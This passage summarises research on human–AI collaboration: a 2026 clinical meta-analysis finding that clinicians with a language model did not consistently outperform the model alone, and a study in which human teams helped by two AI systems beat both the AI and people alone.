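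In a separate meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Although the average effect is negative, there are clear exceptions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams got 81.7% of the questions right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and just over a third for people alone. People improved on systems that knew much more than they did, even though only 7.7% of the final answers differed from what both systems had suggested.
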